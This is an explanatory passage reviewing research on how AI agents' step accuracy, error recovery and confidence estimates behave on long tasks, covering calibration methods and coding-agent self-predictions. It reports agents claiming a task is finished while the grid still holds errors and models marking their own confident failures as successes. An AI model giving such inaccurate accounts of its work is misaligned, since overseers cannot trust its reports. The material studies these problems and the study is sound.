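A falling success rate is weak evidence that later steps are less reliable. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps. Among ten models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% on 5-step procedures to 28% on 95-step ones. A constant error rate of about 4% per step would produce almost the same result, 89% and 25%. When the steps were marked differently, the share fell from 95% to 36%, while a constant rate predicts 47% for the 95-step procedures. The error rate per step may have risen, but by much less than the falling percentages suggest.

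The kinds of mistake did change as the procedures got longer. Errors in keeping track, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found a similar shift in more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. Planning mistakes and forgotten instructions became dominant as tasks grew longer. A language model classified these mistakes, and the researchers checked its labels against human labels on 40 runs.

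Accuracy can also decline at different rates for different parts of the same step. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. The model had to number each record, process it and recognise records it had seen before. Over 20 runs it never misnumbered a record, but its error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later duplicates repeated records from much further back. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the numbering failed in all 20 runs. A single figure for step accuracy would not have shown either the rise in duplicate errors or the numbering failures.

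Some abilities stay nearly perfect up to a limit and then fail abruptly. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in lists of increasing length. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a limit that varied by model, then typically dropped from over 80% to under 20% within a further 10% increase in length. The median limit was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median gain from reasoning was zero. But three models could handle several times as many steps when they could write down a running value, as they could with Sinha and colleagues' total. The models' counting limits correlated with METR's time horizons, but Dai and Fan don't claim that counting predicts success on long tasks. An agent facing a limit like this needs to estimate where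 it is, because the agent should be nearly certain of success below it and of failure above it.

The models of late 2026 still have trouble with long sequences of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, their scores on 13-step tasks were about a fifth of their scores on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in OpenAI's Codex CLI. The software around the model evidently affects how fast performance falls, so an agent shouldn't rely on success rates from the same model in a different setup.

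### A million steps without an error

Errors don't have to build up if something removes them at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to produce the whole solution themselves rarely got beyond five or six disks.

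The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Each call included a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The calls left out the rest of the history, so old mistakes and a long context couldn't affect the model. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

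For every move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are identical, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. When p is close to 1, the error rate after voting is roughly the original error rate raised to the power k. At p = 99.9%, one answer per move would have virtually no chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few votes per step. The actual run finished without a single wrong move.

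These figures assume that repeated answers fail independently. That was nearly true here, since in two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. But over the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. The system reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were signs of confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of sampling and voting. If the most likely answer to any step had been wrong, extra votes would have made the system more likely to choose it.

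The method also needs a task already divided into small steps, with answers that a program can compare. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into moves. The program could count votes without knowing the right answer because two correct answers were identical, but the researchers used known answers to measure p and work out how large a lead to require. Building a billing system meets few of these conditions. Nobody has a complete list of the steps in advance, and two good versions of the same function rarely match word for word. The agent might also misread the specification in the same way in most samples. It could check its code with tests instead, but then its confidence should depend on how many mistakes the tests catch.

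### Getting back on track

An agent can also make a mistake and repair it later. Suppose that an agent on track goes off track with probability a at each step, and that an agent off track gets back with probability b. After t steps, the chance that it is on track is

b/(a + b) + (a/(a + b)) × (1 − a − b)^t.

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the chance of being on track settles at b/(a + b) instead of falling indefinitely. The table shows this chance when a is 0.02.

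| Chance of recovery per step | After 10 steps | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 48% | 37% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 88% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The three agents look much alike after 10 steps, so it is hard to tell from short tasks which kind an agent is. An agent with a recovery rate of 0.10 should be as confident of finishing a 200-step task on track as a 50-step one. It should also worry less about an early mistake than a late one. If it is off track with 50 steps left, it has an 83% chance of being on track at the end, compared with 39% if it has five steps left.

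This holds only if the agent can reverse its mistakes. Tool-using agents can make mistakes they can't reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person or deleting a file with no backup. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the chance of being on track falls to 71% after 100 steps, 60% after 200 and 16% after 1,000. Confidence in a very long task therefore depends mainly on how often the agent makes mistakes it will never repair.

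The agent must also notice the mistake. Serval changed one number in the bookkeeping model's own history, making its count of records 10 too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

Newer models also benefit from learning about a mistake. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the task of filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They stopped 319 runs after a wrong entry and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. When a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few unfinished entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history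 to show the correct entry but left the wrong one in the grid, the share they got right fell from 50% to 44%.

An error-free history helped Sinha and colleagues' models because their task had no grid or codebase where an old error could remain. When an error does remain, hiding it from the agent may stop the agent from repeating it, but also from repairing it. Agents often miss such errors even when nothing is hidden. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues drew their examples, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the grid still held a wrong value.

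Reasoning raises the recovery rate only on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On a logic test that relied more on pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often. *FoE* (2026) describes how a model can reuse a wrong value within a single stretch of reasoning, and how its later "corrections" may change the wording but keep the value. Thinking may protect a model from mistakes in its earlier answers but not from those in its current reasoning.

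### Runs that derail and runs that run out of time

If an agent makes mistakes but rarely recovers, some of its runs should be mostly sound and others mostly broken. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. Across four sets of tasks, wrong steps made up 32% to 65% of failed runs but only 4% to 14% of successful ones. The labelling exaggerates this split, because annotators also marked later steps wrong if they depended on an uncorrected mistake. Fan and colleagues conclude that failure comes from an accumulation of mistakes, but under this rule a single early mistake could produce the same figures. The wrong steps in successful runs show more clearly that agents often succeed despite a mistake.

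*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports a similar split in Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into loops of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear connection to the model's context filling up. The survey concludes that long runs tend to end either well or very badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off a collapse.

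Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to measure such collapses in 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks. They counted a "meltdown" when an agent's choice of tools suddenly became more varied over a window of five steps. The highest rate, 19%, was among the most capable models. This measure is rough, because it would miss an agent that repeats the same call forever and might count one that is trying several sensible approaches. Their scores for partly completed work are more informative. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of under five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of over two hours, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. As tasks get longer, an agent should therefore lower its confidence much faster in software engineering than in document processing.

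When runs can derail, an agent should revise its initial confidence as it works. Suppose 30% of runs derail, at moments spread evenly over the task, and never recover, while the rest succeed. The agent should start with 70% confidence. If it knows it is still on track halfway through, it should raise its confidence to 82%, because half of the derailments would have happened by then. If it knows it has derailed, its confidence should fall to nearly zero.

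On other benchmarks, most failed runs don't derail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 90 minutes for long command-line tasks. Of the 660 unresolved runs, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working, with average scores from 0.10 to 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. Many of the individual steps were correct, but the agents were too slow to finish. In another 19%, the agent stopped early, often apparently believing it had finished. An agent that has completed a fifth of the work after an hour should have low running confidence, even if it is sure every step so far was right.

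## Combining step-by-step confidence into confidence in the whole task

An agent that needs 200 steps to build a billing system could rate its confidence in each step and multiply the ratings to estimate its chance of success, as in the formula p^H. Even if every rating is accurate, the product can be far from the real chance of success, because multiplying leaves out how success at one step is related to success at another.

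### Accurate ratings, wrong product

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying correct confidence ratings for each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task. An agent must get two steps right, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. In one version, both steps succeed if the coin lands heads. The agent correctly rates each step at 50%, and multiplying the ratings gives 25%, but the real chance of success is 50%. In the other version, step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails. The ratings are still correct and their product is still 25%, but the agent can never complete both steps.

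Steps in real work depend on each other less strictly. If the agent misreads the billing specification, it will probably get both the invoice format and the tax calculation wrong, so the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. But if the agent has a fixed time limit, extra care over the invoices may leave too little time for the tax calculation.

For two steps with chances p₁ and p₂ of being right, and correlation ρ between them,

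P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

With two 90% steps and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 85.5%, instead of the 81% from multiplying. Whatever the correlation, the chance that both steps succeed is between 80%, if they never fail together, and 90%, if they always do.

The range between these limits widens quickly as steps are added. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time, the chance that all are right could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. Multiplying the 50 probabilities gives 61%. For 100 such steps, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

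Each step's success rate and the correlation between every pair of steps are not enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose steps 1 and 2 each succeed when their own fair coin lands heads, and step 3 succeeds when the two coins match. Each step succeeds half the time and no two steps are correlated, yet all three succeed together 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% found by multiplying their success rates. If step 3 instead succeeds only when the coins differ, the success rates and correlations stay the same, but all three steps never succeed together.

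### Which probabilities to multiply

Multiplication does give the exact answer if the agent uses different probabilities. Let q_t be the chance that step t is right given that every earlier step was right. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(all T steps right) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

however the steps depend on each other. For the two 90% steps with ρ = 0.5, q₂ is 95%, and 0.90 × 0.95 is 85.5%. In the coin examples, q₂ is 100% in one version and 0 in the other.

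To estimate its chance of a flawless run, the agent therefore needs its accuracy on steps where every earlier step was correct, rather than its average accuracy. The two differ when mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives error rates of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, which would average about 3.3% over a long run. For a 50-step task, raising the average accuracy to the power of 50 gives a 19% chance of a flawless run, while using the accuracy after correct steps gives 21%. The difference is small here because most steps follow a correct one.

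Lin and colleagues derive how far q can stray from the average. Write p_k for the overall chance that step k is right, R_(k−1) for the chance that all the steps before it were right, and ρ_k for the correlation between those two events. Then

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_(k−1)) / R_(k−1)).

The error of the plain product is at most the sum of the absolute values of these gaps. This error can grow with task length because a longer run adds more gaps, and because the last factor rises as flawless starts become rarer. That factor is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still flawless, 1 when half are, and 3 when 10% are. For steps that are right 97% of the time, with a correlation of 0.05, the corresponding gaps are 0.3, 0.9 and 2.6 percentage points. The gap grows because a flawless record becomes stronger evidence of an easy task. Nearly every run is flawless after two steps, but an agent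 still flawless after 100 is probably on an easy task.

The formula is more useful for explaining the error than for bounding it. Lin and colleagues calculate that in a typical 20-step case, the bound exceeds 100 percentage points once the correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it uninformative.

All of this assumes that one wrong step ruins the run, and it depends on what counts as a wrong step. Lin and colleagues consider calling a step correct only if the run can still succeed after it. Under that definition, the run succeeds exactly when every step is correct. The second coin example no longer applies, because a first step that guarantees the second will fail doesn't count as correct. But an agent usually can't observe whether success is still possible, so rating its steps this way would require solving much of the problem that the ratings were supposed to solve.

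### Small overconfidence, multiplied

The agent's confidence ratings may also be wrong. If it rates each step 99% likely to be right, but only 97% of steps are, it will estimate a 61% chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right when the real chance is 22%, assuming the steps are independent.

Overconfident step ratings make their product too high, while positive dependence between steps makes it too low. The two errors can partly cancel, so a product close to the real success rate doesn't prove that the step ratings are sound.

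To separate the effect of overconfidence from that of dependence between errors, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. They asked each chain's questions in one conversation or in separate ones, which made four conditions of 150 chains each. The ECE was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, but between 0.36 and 0.53 when the confidences were multiplied to predict whole chains. Errors were correlated only for mathematics questions in a shared conversation, and that correlation, 0.089, was barely distinguishable from zero. In the decomposition of the product's error for that condition, overconfidence contributed 0.47, about ten times as much as dependence. A fitted rule that ignored dependence removed most of the error.

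Answers to four unrelated questions can depend on each other only slightly, so Lin and colleagues also measured dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps, spread over 134 games. A step counted as correct if it did not increase the number of actions needed to reach the goal, as calculated by the simulator's built-in planner. Over 20 steps, multiplying the average accuracies gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The gap was about 13 percentage points in both cases, but the actual rate rose from about 1.3 times the product to about twice the product.

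The next table shows how strongly a step's correctness correlated with a flawless start in ALFWorld. The researchers compared repeated attempts at the same game so that differences in difficulty between games would not create a correlation.

| What counts as a correct step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not move away from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The simulator allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
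| It moves closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

Llama's 0.021 could be zero, given its margin of error. Qwen's correlation under the first definition was 0.079 when the researchers pooled all the games, more than twice the correlation within a game, so some of the dependence probably came from differences in difficulty between games. The choice of definition mattered even more. In the same runs, steps look almost independent under the most lenient definition but are clearly linked under the strictest.

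In ALFWorld, the models were also underconfident in their steps, unlike on the question chains, where they were overconfident. In the first ten steps, Qwen's stated step confidence averaged 22 points below its actual accuracy. If an agent gives 74% confidence to steps that are right 96% of the time, multiplying ten of its ratings gives 5%, while multiplying the actual accuracies gives 66%. Underconfidence and positive dependence therefore both made the product too low. Yet late in the same runs, the models greatly overstated their chance of finishing the task. An agent can't assume that its step ratings and its overall forecast are biased in the same direction, or that either bias will be the same on another task.

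### Product, minimum and mean

The product is one of several simple rules for combining step confidences. The table applies three of them to made-up runs.

| Step confidences | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 steps at 99% | 61% | 99% | 99% |
| 49 steps at 99%, one at 60% | 37% | 60% | 98% |

The product of the step ratings is right if the steps are independent. The minimum is the highest chance of success the ratings allow, and it is right if the weakest step fails whenever any other step does. The mean doesn't measure the chance of completing every step. It gives a 500-step run the same confidence as a five-step run if their steps are rated alike, and the one doubtful step barely lowers it.

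A rule can still be useful for ranking runs even if its numbers are wrong as probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks that require several tool calls. Three sets came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and the fourth came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. At each turn, the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens of its chosen action. They then combined each run's scores by taking the mean, the minimum, the first score or the last score, and measured how well the result separated successful runs from failed ones.

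No rule worked for every model and task set. With one of the scores, taking the minimum gave GPT-4o mini an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the telecoms tasks, where higher confidence went with failure. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, using the first turn instead of the mean lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.23. Of the 240 combinations of score, rule, model and task set in the main comparison, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, though only 21 were clearly below it after accounting for sampling error. Across the τ²-bench tasks, the best single choice averaged 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

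The step scores may be part of the problem. A high token probability means that the model was likely to produce that wording, not that the action was right. An agent can repeatedly call the wrong tool and assign a high probability to each call.

Lin and colleagues' product used the agent's stated confidence in each step instead. It included only steps already taken, so it fell as a run went on, even if the agent had just completed the hardest part. In ALFWorld, this product ranked Qwen's runs with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for a rule that used only the number of steps so far. Most of the product's ability to rank runs may therefore have come from counting steps.

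### Giving some steps more weight

Doubt about which file to open first matters less than doubt about whether to delete a database. SAUP, short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, weights each step's uncertainty by how much the step matters in its situation. Its inputs are an uncertainty score U for every step and a weight W that depends on the agent's progress. In the form that Bouchard and Chauhan give, the score for a run of N steps is the root mean square of the weighted uncertainties:

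U(run) = √( (1/N) × Σ (W_n × U_n)² ).

For three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the plain average is 0.30. With equal weights, SAUP's formula gives 0.41 because squaring gives large values more influence. If the third step is critical and gets a weight of 2, while the others get 0.5 each, the score rises to 0.81. If the third step hardly matters and gets 0.5, while the others get 1.25 each, the score falls to 0.23. These scores are for ranking runs and should not be read as probabilities of failure.

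The weights are hard to find. One approach compares the text of the run with the original task to see whether the agent has drifted from it, and compares each action with the response to it. SAUP's learned version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state, such as being off course, from signals like these. The model needs examples in which someone has labelled the agent's situation at each step.

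Bouchard and Chauhan tried four weighting schemes inspired by SAUP on the 15 pairings of a model with a τ²-bench task set. The weights depended on the position of the step, on how far the text had drifted, on both, or on a hidden Markov model trained without labels. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.426 to 0.434, compared with 0.426 for equal weights. The hidden Markov model did better than equal weights in only 7 of the 15 pairings.

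The weights brought no consistent gain, but Bouchard and Chauhan stress that they did not faithfully reproduce SAUP. The original method uses runs that record the agent's thoughts, actions and observations separately, and their records did not cleanly separate the thoughts. They also had no labels for the agent's situation. Since equal weights already ranked runs worse than chance, the step scores were probably a bigger problem than the weights. The scores were higher on successful runs than on failed ones, and good weights can do little to correct that.

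### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

SAUP still measures uncertainty one step at a time. In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) argue that this misses uncertainty carried over from earlier steps. For example, an agent looking for a file might be equally likely to choose the home folder or the system folder at the first step, then always search the folder it chose at the second. Measuring only the second step would show no uncertainty, although the agent could easily be searching the wrong folder.

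Duan and colleagues split the uncertainty of a decision into these two parts. If x is the task and y_t is the decision at step t,

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) + I(y_t ; y_1, …, y_(t−1) | x).

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about the current one. The first term is the uncertainty of the current step once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the uncertainty inherited from those decisions. In the file search, the first term is zero and the second is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

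Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every sequence of decisions the agent could have made. UProp samples instead:

1. At each step, the model generates ten possible decisions. The method picks one at random, according to their probabilities, and continues from there until the run ends.
2. The probabilities of the ten samples give an estimate of the current step's own uncertainty.
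3. The inherited part depends on how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the decision taken. If they were nearly identical, the later steps inherit little uncertainty. The method uses a simple text comparison for this.
4. The method adds up both parts over the run and adjusts for the number of steps, since longer runs would otherwise always look more uncertain. It then averages the result over ten runs.

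A 20-step task therefore requires generating about 2,000 decisions. The output is again a score for ranking, so turning it into a percentage would require known outcomes.

Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven existing measures, each averaged over the steps, on five models including GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V3. On Linux tasks from AgentBench, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, and the best of the other measures had 0.748. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. UProp beat every other measure for four of the five models on each benchmark, but its margin for GPT-4.1 nano was only 0.002 on both.

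Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by between 4 and 7 points, which is good evidence that it carries useful information. Duan and colleagues also found that inherited uncertainty made up most of the total after the first few steps, but this is less informative because later steps have more earlier decisions to inherit from. Like any total of entropies, the sum can also be high when success is not in doubt. For example, an agent that could fix a bug equally well in either of two files inherits as much uncertainty as one that may be searching the wrong folder.

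The theory also assumes that the same decisions always produce the same responses, an assumption that fails if a website changes or another person edits the code.

### Allowing for repairs

Multiplying step confidences together makes every mistake final, and neither SAUP nor UProp includes the chance that the agent will repair one. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), as described in the survey by Lin and colleagues, instead sort the agent's situation at each step into a few states and estimate how often it moves from one to another. Success and failure are final states, so confidence in the whole task is the chance of ending in success from the current state.

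For example, an agent that is on track might finish at the next step with probability 10%, go off track with probability 5%, and otherwise carry on. An agent off track might get back with probability 10%, fail for good with probability 5%, and otherwise stay off track. If r is the chance of eventual success from each state,

r(on) = 0.10 + 0.05 × r(off) + 0.85 × r(on)

r(off) = 0.10 × r(on) + 0.85 × r(off).

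The solution is 86% for an agent on track and 57% for one off track. The same two equations apply however long the run has been going, and a mistake lowers confidence without reducing it to zero. Their weak point is that they assume the current state contains everything relevant. An agent that has been off track for 40 steps may be much less likely to succeed than one that has just made its first mistake, but the model would give both 57%.

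### Comparing whole runs

Another way to avoid combining confidence across steps is to repeat the task and see whether the runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times, with some randomness, and compared which tools the agent used. They also had a separate model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. They tried a method that needs no extra runs as well, in which the agent read the transcript of its finished run and judged whether it had succeeded.

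| Source of the confidence score | Extra runs | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities at each turn | 0 | 0.63 |
| The agent's judgement of its transcript | 0 | 0.69 |
| Agreement in the actions taken | 3 | 0.71 |
| Agreement in the outcome, according to a judge | 3 | 0.69 |

For each pair of model and task set, the averages use the best score of each kind, chosen after seeing the results. Token probabilities came last in this table even though this method favours them, because their best score was chosen from at least a dozen options, compared with only two for the agent's judgement.

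Agreement between runs can be misleading because an agent can fail in the same way every time. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and the judge's score had an AUROC of 0.34. Repeating a run is also impractical if it sends emails or deletes files. The agent could instead resample only its next action, keeping everything before it fixed. On the airline tasks, this gave GPT-4o mini an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.65 for the judge's comparison of whole runs. With only 50 tasks and 12 successes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

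### Fitting a model to finished runs

With enough finished runs whose outcomes are known, nobody has to choose a combining rule in advance. Lin and colleagues suggest that it may then be better to fit the probability of success directly. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, do this with a method they call Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Its input is the probability of every token the agent generated during the run. From these, the method calculates 48 features of four kinds:

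- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how much it varies within a step;
- its level at the first and last steps;
- the size of the run, such as the number of steps and their length in tokens.

A logistic regression turns the features x into a probability,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))),

where w holds one weight per feature and b sets the overall level. The researchers choose w and b to fit the known outcomes, with a penalty on large weights. One version of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving a shorter list of features. The model is deliberately simple because labelled runs are expensive. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks when the researchers trained both on 100 to 400 runs.

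The table compares the shorter-list version with the agent's stated confidence. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains very hard questions from many fields.

| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, fitted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

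The improvement on HLE comes mostly from correcting the average level of confidence. A model fitted to HLE runs learns how rarely the agent succeeds there, which is enough to remove most of the ECE, but it is only slightly better than the agent at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, rescaling the last step's token probabilities already gave an ECE of 0.071, so the other features barely improved calibration, but they raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75.

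Across eight benchmarks, the most important feature was usually one from the first or last step. These features dominated on GPQA, while on SimpleQA the weight was spread more evenly over changes between steps, variation within steps and position. Features from the last step are available only when the run is over, so the fitted model in this form can't provide a confidence estimate during the run.

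Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on one benchmark and applied it to others. When trained on SimpleQA, it worked as well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as a model trained on HotpotQA itself (ECE of 0.070 against 0.082). On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a model trained on GPQA. When trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied to HLE, it ranked the runs as well as a model trained on HLE (AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much further from the actual success rate (ECE of 0.504 against 0.031).

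Zhang and colleagues trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, the set of research questions that require tools. It was better calibrated than a model trained on GAIA, with an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142, but worse at distinguishing successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686. Its Brier score was 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

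A change in task length could cause the same trouble as a change of subject. With the number of steps as a feature, the fitted model can learn that longer runs fail more often, but only over the lengths in its training data. If those runs lasted ten steps, applying that feature's weight to a billing system task that takes 200 steps would be extrapolation.

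## What agents say about their chances before, during and after a task

When a new kind of task has no finished runs with known outcomes to fit a model to, a user can still ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Two studies compare such estimates with actual results on coding tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent, built on the same model, judge the first one's chances. Both studies found the agents far too confident. During a run, though, confidence rose for several models in the first study and fell for every model in the second.

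### Predictions about single-step tasks

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, which a model can answer in one go. They showed each model a problem, told it not to solve it yet, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt also said that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. Reasoning models gave this estimate with their reasoning switched off, because otherwise they could have solved the problem first and reported their confidence in a finished answer. The model then wrote the code in a separate conversation.

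Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate on coding problems, though most did better than chance at predicting which ones they would solve. Overconfidence shrank steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most of the Claude models were also worse than several GPT and Llama models at predicting which problems they would solve, so being better at coding evidently doesn't make a model better at these predictions.

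### Nine contracts, half of them out of reach

The next experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues gave each model the role of a software contractor and offered it nine coding contracts, one at a time. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result, and all of this stayed in the conversation. The instructions described past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

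The researchers drew the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable problems. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before, so a model's confidence should have averaged 50%. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

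On the ninth contract, every model's average confidence was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its confidence or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its confidence only modestly, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It got no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but declining more contracts can be enough to raise profit. A model that accepts half the contracts and gets 65% of those right earns 15 cents per contract offered, even if it would earn nothing by accepting them all.

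The models almost always accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above a certain cut-off and declined the rest. Their cut-offs were cautious, so they turned down some contracts that would have been profitable at the odds they stated. This caution offset part of their overconfidence, but an agent that overstates its chances will still take on work it should refuse.

A longer record of past tasks helps more when a program calculates the success rate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stored a model's past tasks with its stated confidence and the graded result. After each new run, their method found the 50 past cases most similar in both task and stated confidence and calculated their success rate. It then averaged that rate with a new estimate the model gave after reading the cases. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated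 apps, the average AUROC for four models rose from 0.72 to 0.86. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The method needed grades from an outside source, because when the model graded its own past runs, it marked its confident failures as successes, which made the record less useful than one with no grades.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, which was rarely too few. After each call, the researchers told it how many it had used and asked it to estimate its chance of fixing the bug with the calls it had left. They also told it that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, with two reasoning models in each set.

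Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

Only four of the ten models became significantly better at telling success from failure, as measured by AUROC, between their first tool call and submission. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose both on tasks they went on to solve and, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail, and the gap between the two eventually narrowed. AUROC partly recovered for several Sonnet models when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted.

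These AUROCs compare different runs at the same step, so a model could not score well just by becoming more confident near the end of a run. It could still score well by distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones.

### Estimates by a second agent

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes, averaging 107 lines across about four files. Runs lasted up to roughly 15 minutes. The second agent could read the code at every stage but not run or change it. The table shows the average estimates, some calculated from the reported gap between confidence and success.

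| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
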